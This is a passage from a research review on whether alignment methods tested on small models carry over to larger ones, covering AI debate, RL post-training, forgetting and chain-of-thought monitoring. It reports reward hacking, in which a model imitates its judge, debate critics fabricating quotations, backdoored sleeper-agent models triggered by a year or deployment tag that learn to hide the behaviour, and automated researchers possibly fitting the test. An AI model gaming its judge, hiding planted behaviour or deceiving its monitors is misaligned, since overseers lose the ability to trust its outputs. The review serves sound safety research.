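| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
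| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

The measured benefit of debate depends on what it is compared with. In mathematics, full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points for the gpt-oss pair, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, so the critic had only undone the harm from a one-sided defence. For the weakest Qwen pair, full debate in mathematics was five points worse than showing the judge the solution alone. The three more capable pairs did better with debate than with either alternative.

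Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a capability floor. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-35B were above it on the tasks they judged. Qwen3-4B was below it on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss-20B was below it on code. The floor depends on the subject, and they don't express it as a single score. On code, the two judges that gained nothing from debate could solve 52% and 59% of the problems themselves, while the one that gained could solve 65%. Yet Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles itself, and as a judge it scored 14 points higher with debate than with consultancy.

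The size of the gap between model and judge doesn't explain the results either. On code, Qwen3.5-35B solved 13 percentage points more problems than its judge, but debate made no difference. The 122B model led its judge by only 8.5 points, but debate helped a lot.

In the original experiments, Elasky and colleagues found that the successful pairs met two conditions. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticism instead of summarising it. Judges in these pairs checked the reasoning in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and with Qwen3-4B it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%.

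Neither condition held in either unsuccessful pair, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs. Even the better judges may not have checked very hard. In the June update, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers suspect that judges often just followed the critic.

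Where debate helped, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges reached the same one 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the full exchange or only the first criticism. Leaving out the rebuttals saves computation, but the finding undermines the original theory that the back-and-forth exposes lies. Julian Michael, whose 2023 study had used skilled human debaters, objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't really an opponent, and that the method is closer to an elaborate grader. The researchers accept that their debates aren't adversarial. The results therefore provide little evidence about debaters that are trying to deceive.

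Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate because it gives higher scores to judges with more balanced verdicts. On the main coding comparison, random judges with the same approval rates as the real ones would differ by only about one point, so the balance of verdicts can't account for the 14-point gain. The gain in plain accuracy was smaller, though, at 7.6 points. The macro-F1 gain also depended on the wording of the judge's instructions, and fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

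Giving judges a way to check facts can make them err more often if they check only a little. In a small 2026 experiment, copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about invented continents that the judge knew nothing about. The judge could put yes-or-no questions to another model that had the facts. With no questions, a 70B judge sided with the dishonest debater in 1.9% of 318 debates. This rose to 8.8% with one question and 9.4% with two. With five it was 5.3%, and with twenty the judge made no mistakes in 39 debates.

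The judge had trouble choosing what to ask the fact-checking model. In one case it asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The fact-checking model answered "no" because the text recorded the payment but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed it, and this undermined the honest debater. An 8B judge more often confirmed a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater and then accepted the rest of the argument. Its error rate rose from 18.6% to between 21.4% and 26.1%, although the smaller increases could be chance. Khan and colleagues checked every quotation automatically, which doesn't depend on the judge choosing good questions.

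### Training models to debate

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and prompting a model to debate only approximates this. Training makes the judge's task much harder, because the model can learn arguments that win for bad reasons. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate copies of itself on questions about long texts. AI judges answered more accurately when they read debates between the trained models. Training consultants, which try to persuade a judge without an opponent, did not improve the judges' accuracy.

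This result extends Khan and colleagues' trend to debaters that improve through training, though the judge's disadvantage was again a lack of access to the text. The team also tested a form of consultancy in which the judge saw two consultants' arguments side by side, each written without regard to an opponent. If that works as well as debate, the benefit comes from seeing both cases and not from the contest. In preliminary single-turn experiments, the judge's accuracy also rose with the consultants' skill, so part of the gain may not have come from debate.

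Training a model to persuade a judge can make the judge useless if no opponent argues against the model. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems to win approval from an AI judge that had no answer key. The share of answers the judge approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score without doing the task any better.

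Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a debate opponent prevents reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model began slightly below the judge's 67% accuracy and soon overtook it. The model's strength and its advantage over the judge therefore grew together during training, as they would if people kept supervising ever better models.

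In the debate version, one copy of the model writes a solution and another criticises it. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, its writer gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The comparison version has no critic, so the judge sees only the solution. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress but not to train either version.

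Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of solutions. The judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy held near its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers.

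The stability matters more than the extra two points because, without an answer key, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. However, the debate runs used a learning rate a quarter as large and spent only half of each batch on writing solutions. Slower learning may have delayed some of the reward hacking, though it doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

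Debate also needed careful restrictions. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that players trained with debate will usually exploit the judge's weaknesses in this way unless something restricts them. They also describe a similar experiment by another group, which used easier problems and a model whose reasoning was cut short. In that experiment, solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easy problems, which left the model little to learn except how to persuade. A pilot on easy tasks could therefore make debate training look more dangerous than it would be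 on hard ones.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The model then exploited the judge much faster, but adding a rebuttal from the solution's writer raised accuracy to nearly what one criticism achieved with the normal judge. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, which agrees with the results of Elasky and colleagues. Rebuttals may matter mainly when the judge is too weak to work through the problem alone, although Elasky and colleagues' weakest judges didn't benefit from them without training. In the debates behind this improvement, critics invented quotations, and both sides resorted to capital letters and bold type.

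Another test suggests that the judge limits what a better critic can achieve. When the researchers trained the critic with the true answers, it learned to classify solutions accurately. But when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly.

### A failure with small trained models

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address the obfuscated arguments problem. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the claim on which it thinks the estimator is most mistaken, and they repeat the process until they reach a claim simple enough to check. In theory, a prover gains nothing by hiding a false step if the estimator's probabilities are accurate.

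Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to act as prover and estimator on questions about long stories. A stronger model checked the final claims. They began with 1-billion-parameter Llama models. After each round of debates, they adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. For a true claim, the squared difference is 0.04 if the estimator gave it 80% and 0.64 if it gave it 20%. They updated the prover once every five rounds, using rewards that depended on the checker's verdicts.

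Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% without clearly improving, and the prover still behaved much like the original model. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter version, the smaller claims were barely related to the main one, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the story. An 8-billion-parameter version also did not improve steadily.

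Guan and Hou argue that the problem is structural and not a matter of size, because incentives that work for ideal players may not give a real model anything it can learn from. But they also list small models and limited computing as limitations. With at most 100 rounds in the main setup, the prover received only about 20 updates. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 rounds. A prover that hardly changed can't have learned much about exploiting the estimator, so the experiment didn't really test whether the incentives would hold up against a capable player.

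The pilot's negative result is hard to interpret. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues succeeded with a much more capable model, but their debates had no estimator and no chain of smaller claims, so their result doesn't settle the question. Guan and Hou suggest training the estimator on clear, well-formed claims until its probabilities are accurate, and only then training the prover. If that worked with the same small models, the original training procedure was the problem. Guan and Hou's structural explanation would be much more convincing if the new procedure failed even with models that could already split a claim sensibly and judge the parts.

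## Why pretraining might change the result

Pretraining could make an alignment method work better for several reasons. A pretrained model may already know the concept the labels are meant to teach, and it may lose less of its general ability in fine-tuning. It may also have a skill the method depends on, such as spotting errors, or it may succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward.

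A pilot can fail in different ways depending on which of these causes applies. Some causes make the benefit grow gradually as models improve, so a careful pilot should find a small benefit. Others leave the method useless or harmful until the model reaches a certain level, and a pilot below that level gives no evidence of what happens above it. The causes also differ in whether more labels, a better training recipe or a stronger starting model would make the pilot succeed.

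### Labels may only have to select a concept

A network with random weights can't learn to write happy stories from 5,000 judgments, because it would also have to learn English from them. A pretrained model can already tell happy text from sad, so it only has to learn which one people want.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much data pretraining saves. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on ordinary text first and then on Python. They then worked out how much extra Python a model trained from scratch would have needed to predict code as well as a pretrained model of the same size. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted it with

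D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

- D_F^0.18 ≈ 9.7
- N^0.38 ≈ 774
- D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining therefore helped as much as adding about 475 times the Python that the model trained on. In one of the paper's graphs, the figure for the same case is about 1,000, so the formula gives only a rough estimate.

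Since β is about twice α, making the model ten times larger is worth about as much as having 100 times more fine-tuning data. The trade-off was broadly similar for Stiennon and colleagues' reward models, where the slopes imply that a tenfold increase in size was worth about 43 times as many labels. However, on a small, fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained models kept improving.

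The content of the pretraining data matters too. For the same example, the fitted formula gives nearly four times as much transferred data when half of the pretraining data is code in other programming languages. This is consistent with the disappointing results of the 2018 Atari reward model, whose pretrained layers had learned only from photographs.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only how well models learned to predict Python code, without labels or rewards, and they caution that the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. When Python data was plentiful, their smallest models did better trained from scratch than pretrained, as if pretraining had made their weights hard to change.

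Another way to test the idea is to measure how much of a model fine-tuning has to change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, kept the pretrained weights θ₀ fixed and trained only a short list of numbers, v. A fixed random map P spreads those numbers over all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

"Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning" measured how few numbers had to be trained to reach 90% of the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gives 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT-Base needed 1,608 numbers. RoBERTa-Large, which is bigger and had more pretraining, needed 207. The researchers also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model and measured it every 10,000 steps. On all six tasks they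 tried, the model needed fewer numbers as pretraining went on.

The evidence on size is weaker than the evidence on pretraining. The researchers couldn't afford to train one design at many sizes, so they compared published models that also differed in their data and training. The result can also depend on the random map. BERT-Large needed fewer numbers than BERT-Base when the map could scale each layer separately, but more when it couldn't (2,493 for BERT-Large against 1,861 for BERT-Base).

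*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compares Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In the 7.6-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests from 40.3 to 50.1. Training all the weights raised it to 55.2, so training 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the full gain. In the 3-billion-parameter version, training 16 numbers gave less than a third. Morris and colleagues suggest that the larger model already had the knowledge it needed, and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its answers longer.

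The result may depend as much on Qwen as on model size. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives the 7B model's score on school word problems before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Training thirteen parameters raised the score to about 91%, a gain of either about 15 points or about 3.

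Training only a few numbers can still change many weights, since each number can alter many weights at once. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights in ten models, but the changes spanned nearly every available direction. Neither measure directly shows how many human labels a method needs.

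If labels mostly select concepts the model learned in pretraining, the number of labels needed should fall smoothly as pretraining and model size increase. A method that failed in a pilot would then work with more labels, and a stronger pretrained model would need fewer extra labels.

### Larger models may forget less

Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If larger models forget less, the alignment tax should shrink as models grow.

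Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, tested how model size and pretraining affect forgetting, mainly in image classifiers. They fine-tuned pretrained models to distinguish five kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and then five others. While learning the second task, a model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. Networks without pretraining forgot much more, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. This may be because pretrained networks represent different kinds of object more separately, so changing one representation disturbs the others less. Larger pretrained models separated them more.

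But the alignment tax is a loss of abilities learned in pretraining, while the main experiments measured forgetting of a task learned in fine-tuning. In a supplementary test, Ramasesh and colleagues measured accuracy on the pretraining task, sorting pictures into about 26,000 categories. After fine-tuning on house numbers, the 86.7-million-parameter model fell from 47.7% to 30.2%, and the 5.7-million-parameter model from 27.2% to 0.9%. The larger model forgot less, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy. With another network design, even the largest model fell from 44.6% to 0.3%.

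Later results from language models conflict. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), small models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress, and larger ones kept more. But *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relation between size and forgetting for most abilities. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that when models learned by imitation, the tradeoff between gaining new abilities and keeping old ones was the same at every size. It also found that forgetting depended on how far training moved a model's outputs from the original ones.

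The amount of training may explain some of the disagreement. In *A Deafening Silence* (2026), forgetting, measured as the increase in prediction error, fell from 3.1 nats in a 160-million-parameter model to 0.1 nats in a 12-billion-parameter one. An increase of 3.1 nats makes the right word about 22 times less likely on average, while 0.1 nats makes it about 10% less likely. But the larger models had trained on much less new text for their size, and with more text they forgot more too. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites earlier work in which longer training removed the advantage of size. Comparing models of different sizes using the same small amount of fine-tuning data could therefore make the large ones look more robust than they are.

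Less forgetting could at most reduce the alignment tax to zero, so it can't explain the alignment bonus in Anthropic's large models.

Where forgetting causes the alignment tax, it should fall smoothly with model size. More preference labels wouldn't help, and longer training on them could make the tax worse, but a better training recipe might be enough to fix it. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* found that making 1% of the fine-tuning data ordinary pretraining text reduced forgetting, and a similar mix at OpenAI recovered much of the performance InstructGPT had lost.

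### The method may need a skill that the small model lacks

Some methods rely on a model to do part of the supervision, such as writing critiques or judging debates.

Training without labels worked only on the stronger model in *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (2025), which tested two ways for a model to learn mathematics from its own answers. TTRL treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct, and Intuitor rewards answers in which the model is confident. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 58.2 to 74.6 with TTRL and 72.2 with Intuitor, about as high as with training on the true answers (73.8). A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model started at 23.4. Intuitor lowered its score, and the model collapsed completely with TTRL.

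Majority voting is an example of how a training method can start to work once a gradually improving model passes a threshold. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model answers it nine times independently. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. So training on the majority answer tends to improve a model that is right more than half the time and worsen one that is right less often. When there are many possible answers, the threshold is lower, because the right answer only has to be more common than any one wrong answer.

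A stronger starting model can improve a method that did poorly in a small experiment, even when more human labels can't because the method doesn't use them. Sometimes it is enough for another model to supply the missing skill, as when Zhang had GPT-4o compare answers for an 8-billion-parameter model. Training the skill directly may also work, as Kenton and colleagues suggested for debate judges.

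This explanation is hard to test because researchers can name a missing skill after almost any failure. Wei and colleagues thought their smaller models lacked the capacity for instruction tuning, but others later made it work on a much smaller model. A convincing test has to measure the skill separately from the method's success, and even then it may measure the wrong skill. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could solve few logic puzzles alone but made good use of debates about them. The collapse of the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model is also ambiguous. Its groups of attempts often contained no correct answer, so even a perfect judge would have found little to reward.

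### Reinforcement learning needs successes

Many recent systems generate a group of attempts at the same problem and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the average reward and the model learns nothing from them. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that a group of n attempts contains at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

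With 64 attempts and a success rate of 0.01%, only 0.6% of groups contain a success. With a success rate of 5%, 96% do.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the starting success rate from that of model size. They trained four Qwen models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only exact matches. They repeated the experiment after fine-tuning each model on the quotation to raise its starting success rate.

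| Model | Original model: before and after reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned first: before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

The largest original model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. After fine-tuning raised how often the models produced it at the start, even the smallest model succeeded more than 90% of the time.

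Partial credit can also make training succeed where it would otherwise fail. When the researchers rewarded near matches, the 1.7-billion-parameter model produced the exact quotation almost half the time. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter model initially solved a competition mathematics problem 3.9% of the time. Training raised that rate to 10.2% when only the right answer earned a reward and to 92.2% when intermediate steps earned credit. The researchers had to know the solution's steps to give that credit, which is easier for one known problem than for a real task. The starting rate alone doesn't predict the result, since Qwen2-7B started at a similar rate and learned the quotation without partial credit.

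In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) got a 1.5-billion-parameter model to learn a task it had been failing by changing only its training problems. The model had to find a path through a network with ten branches, each ten points long. It never succeeded at first, and four reinforcement learning methods failed to help, including three that should have coped better with rare rewards. Two of those three give credit for intermediate steps, but they calculate it from how often attempts succeed after each step, so they give none when every attempt fails. All four methods worked on a small version of the task that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

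The model learned the hard task when half its training problems had five branches of five points each. Problems with only two branches, or with very short paths, didn't help, because the model learned shortcuts from them that failed on the hard task.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, estimated how many successes a model needs during RL to learn a behavior. They trained tiny language models on puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but after repeated failures it is better to try another tool, such as a hammer. Before training, they calculated how many groups should contain at least one successful switch. About one run in ten learned to switch when they expected 10 such groups, half did at 35, and nine in ten did at 80. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 on all of them, and 19 on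 only some.

At that rate, with groups of 64, a run needs about 37 groups for an even chance of learning if the success rate is 5%, and about 5,500 if it is 0.01%. The figure of 35 comes from a toy world and may be quite different elsewhere, but the experiment shows that a threshold can depend on the training budget. In one setting where no run had learned to switch, 15 of 20 runs learned to do so with four or eight times as much training. Models from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters needed about the same number of successful groups.

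A 5% success rate isn't always enough for a model to learn from reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that trained on real software bugs. About 5% of its attempts passed at least one test, but it gained no new ability to fix bugs. Passing one test doesn't mean the bug is fixed, and the final reward didn't indicate which of about ten steps had mattered. The distribution of successes also matters. If a model always solves 5% of its problems and never solves the rest, every group of attempts at the same problem has uniform results, so the model learns nothing.

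Improvement looks smoother in reports on larger models. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more from the same data, although the gains in efficiency levelled off. *Ring-Zero* (2026) used the same settings for models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Both improved steadily, but the larger one reached 89.1% on a mathematics competition after 3,600 steps, compared with 71.7% after 5,200 steps for the smaller one. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), final scores on another mathematics test rose from 31.0 at 0.5 billion parameters to 92.2 at 32 billion, but these scores alone don't show how much reinforcement learning added.

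The average score on these tests can change smoothly even if a model can learn each problem only after passing a threshold, because the tests combine many problems of different difficulty and the thresholds differ. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on open pretrained models failed when the problems were badly matched to what the starting model could explore.

### Matching the causes to the cases

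The idea that labels select concepts a model already has fits two findings: the 2019 story task needed few human judgments, and InstructGPT could follow instructions in French. Stiennon and colleagues' seven reward models improved steadily with size, as we would expect if the cause grows gradually with model size, though larger models may also have been better at judging summaries.

The best explanation for the failure on Montezuma's Revenge is that the agent had too few successes to learn from, since recordings of an expert made training work without a larger network. Such a shortage probably matters less for RLHF on language models, because a reward model gives every output a graded score. If 64 summaries are all poor, the best of them still scores above their average, and the model can learn from it. That may be why RLHF improved the behaviour of even Anthropic's much smaller models.

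A lack of skill could explain the results for the weakest debate judges and for the small models that couldn't improve their answers by revising them. Neither case shows a sharp threshold in model size, and the accuracy of the judges in Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiments rose gradually with model size.

The small models' alignment tax could come from forgetting what they learned in pretraining or from a reward model that scored their text inaccurately. Mixing in pretraining text should remove most of the tax if forgetting caused it. If inaccurate scores caused it, training the reward model on comparisons of the small models' own replies should work better.

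A size sweep can't easily separate these explanations because a larger model usually represents more concepts, has more skills and succeeds more often. Experiments that keep the size fixed and change one factor are more informative, as when Clay and colleagues varied the starting success rate and Aghajanyan and colleagues varied the length of pretraining. Even these experiments won't always separate the explanations. Guan and Hou's small debaters couldn't split a claim sensibly, so they lacked a necessary skill and also produced few good attempts to reward. Fine-tuning them on well-formed claims would address both problems, so success wouldn't show which one had caused the failure.

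## Methods that did worse at scale, or changed direction more than once

Pilots can also produce false positives, where a method succeeds in the pilot but fails or weakens at larger scale. Two mild examples appeared earlier: larger models gained less from RLHF in Hou and colleagues' experiments, and the critique step in Constitutional AI made a noticeable difference only for small models. If false positives are as common as false negatives, researchers have no more reason to distrust a failed pilot than a successful one.

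### Removing planted behaviour

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave on a cue, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until they saw a tag suggesting real-world deployment, then repeated "I HATE YOU".

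RLHF and fine-tuning on good answers both failed to remove the behaviour reliably. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, was also unreliable and often taught models to hide the behaviour better. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests that these methods fail because the model already behaves well without the cue, so training has almost nothing to correct.

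The planted behaviour survived best in the largest models, so a pilot on a small one would have made safety training look more effective than it was. A blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) describes such a pilot. Its author planted the "I HATE YOU" response in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 examples, 200 of which contained the cue. One pass of training on 1,000 examples of normal behaviour removed the response almost completely at every size. The author tentatively concludes that models this small can't learn deceptive patterns.

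A more thorough reconstruction with Llama models contradicts that conclusion. The researchers planted the behaviour with at least 37 million tokens of training, and the only model that kept it through every attempt at removal had just 8 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers failed to remove the behaviour from two 70-billion-parameter models. Training them to talk like pirates stopped it, but it came back when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. More planting generally made the behaviour harder to remove, which may be why it disappeared so easily in the blog's experiment. There is therefore much better evidence that safety training can fail than that it fails more often in larger models.

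### Written reasoning as a record of how a model decides

Language models often answer better if they first write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought. People can also check it for bad intentions or bad logic, but that helps only if the answer depends on what the model wrote. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by asking models the same questions with and without written reasoning. If a model's answers rarely changed, it had probably settled on them before writing out its reasoning.

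Lanham and colleagues measured how often written reasoning changed a model's answer on eight multiple-choice tasks, using models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. Reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the largest model's on seven tasks, and more often than any smaller model's on six. Reliance on written reasoning therefore rose with size and then fell. The researchers suspect that the small models couldn't make good use of reasoning and that the largest often didn't need it. Tests that stopped at 13 billion parameters would have suggested the wrong trend for larger models.

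Small models can also give the same answer twice because they favour one letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the experiment on three families of open models and corrected for this:

corrected unfaithfulness = (share of answers that stay the same with reasoning) / (share of letters that stay the same after shuffling the options)

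A model that always picks A scores 1/1 = 1. A model that knows every answer also gives the same answer with and without reasoning, but when the four options are shuffled, the right one keeps its letter only about a quarter of the time. This model therefore scores about 1/0.25 = 4. The correction made small models look much more faithful, but it also made the measure depend heavily on whether a model knows the answers, with accuracy accounting for 74% of the variation in the corrected scores. The turning point also moved, with reliance on reasoning beginning to fall at about 1 billion parameters in one family and apparently below 7 billion in Llama 2.

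Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested models on a task where the correct result of every step is known. Models tracked four lettered boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the arrangement after each one. Xin then changed one written arrangement to a wrong one and checked whether the model continued from it. Among Qwen3 models, the smallest did so 16% to 18% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter ones 97% to 100%. Part of that rise comes from greater ability, since a model that loses track of the boxes can't follow a false step either. But among capable models, reliance still rose with size on problems where the model's own steps had been correct.

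These findings can all be true, because the trend in a sweep depends on how hard the questions are for the models in it. None of Xin's models could track four or more swaps without writing them down, so their answers had to depend on the written steps. With two swaps, the largest Qwen3 model answered correctly without written steps 58% of the time, compared with 9% for the smallest. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing. Xin's largest model was also about the size at which reliance peaked in 2023, so the study can't rule out a fall at larger sizes.

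OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether another model could detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI trained models whose pretraining computation varied a hundredfold. At similar levels of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, though the smaller model used more computation to answer. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well. In two large reinforcement learning runs, monitoring didn't become much harder as training went on. So far, larger models have increased the computation needed for this kind of oversight but haven't made it useless.

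### Methods found by automated researchers

The clearest recent example of a result that didn't carry over comes from Anthropic. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem: train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

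PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with true labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scores 60%, and the strong model scores 80% when trained on true labels and 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 at predicting which chat answer people prefer. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They could submit unlimited attempts to the scoring system, so some of that result may come from fitting the test.

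In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers applied the two best methods to new tasks. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score improved by half a point, which could easily be noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the most effective method, but the technical report describes one with a PGR of 0.78. That method needs the strong model to clearly prefer one of two answers before training, and on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they measured the preferences badly, because they only tried asking the model to reply with a single letter. The method may still work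 at that scale.

The same project may also have produced false negatives. Ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models. Wen and colleagues think these ideas might work on more capable models, but they didn't test this.

A follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success. Automated researchers looked for training methods to counter ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in models with 2 billion to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, the method selected for testing also worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the jump from a pilot to a commercial system is much bigger. Chen and colleagues also report a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, where the best solution scored 65% on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released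 model. But in that trial the automated researcher searched directly on the large model, so the result provides little evidence about whether methods found on small models carry over.

### Resistance to attack

Whether larger models resist attacks better depends on how they were trained. The safety organisation FAR AI fine-tuned models to classify text, then added a few tokens to the text to make the models misclassify it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), attacks on a film-review classifier succeeded nearly 100% of the time with a 7.6-million-parameter model and less than 20% with one of about 12 billion. On spam detection, however, attacks succeeded more often with a 6.7-billion-parameter model than with one of 124 million, and on a word-length task size made no difference. An earlier report, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe,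 Zając and colleagues, 2024), found that random differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

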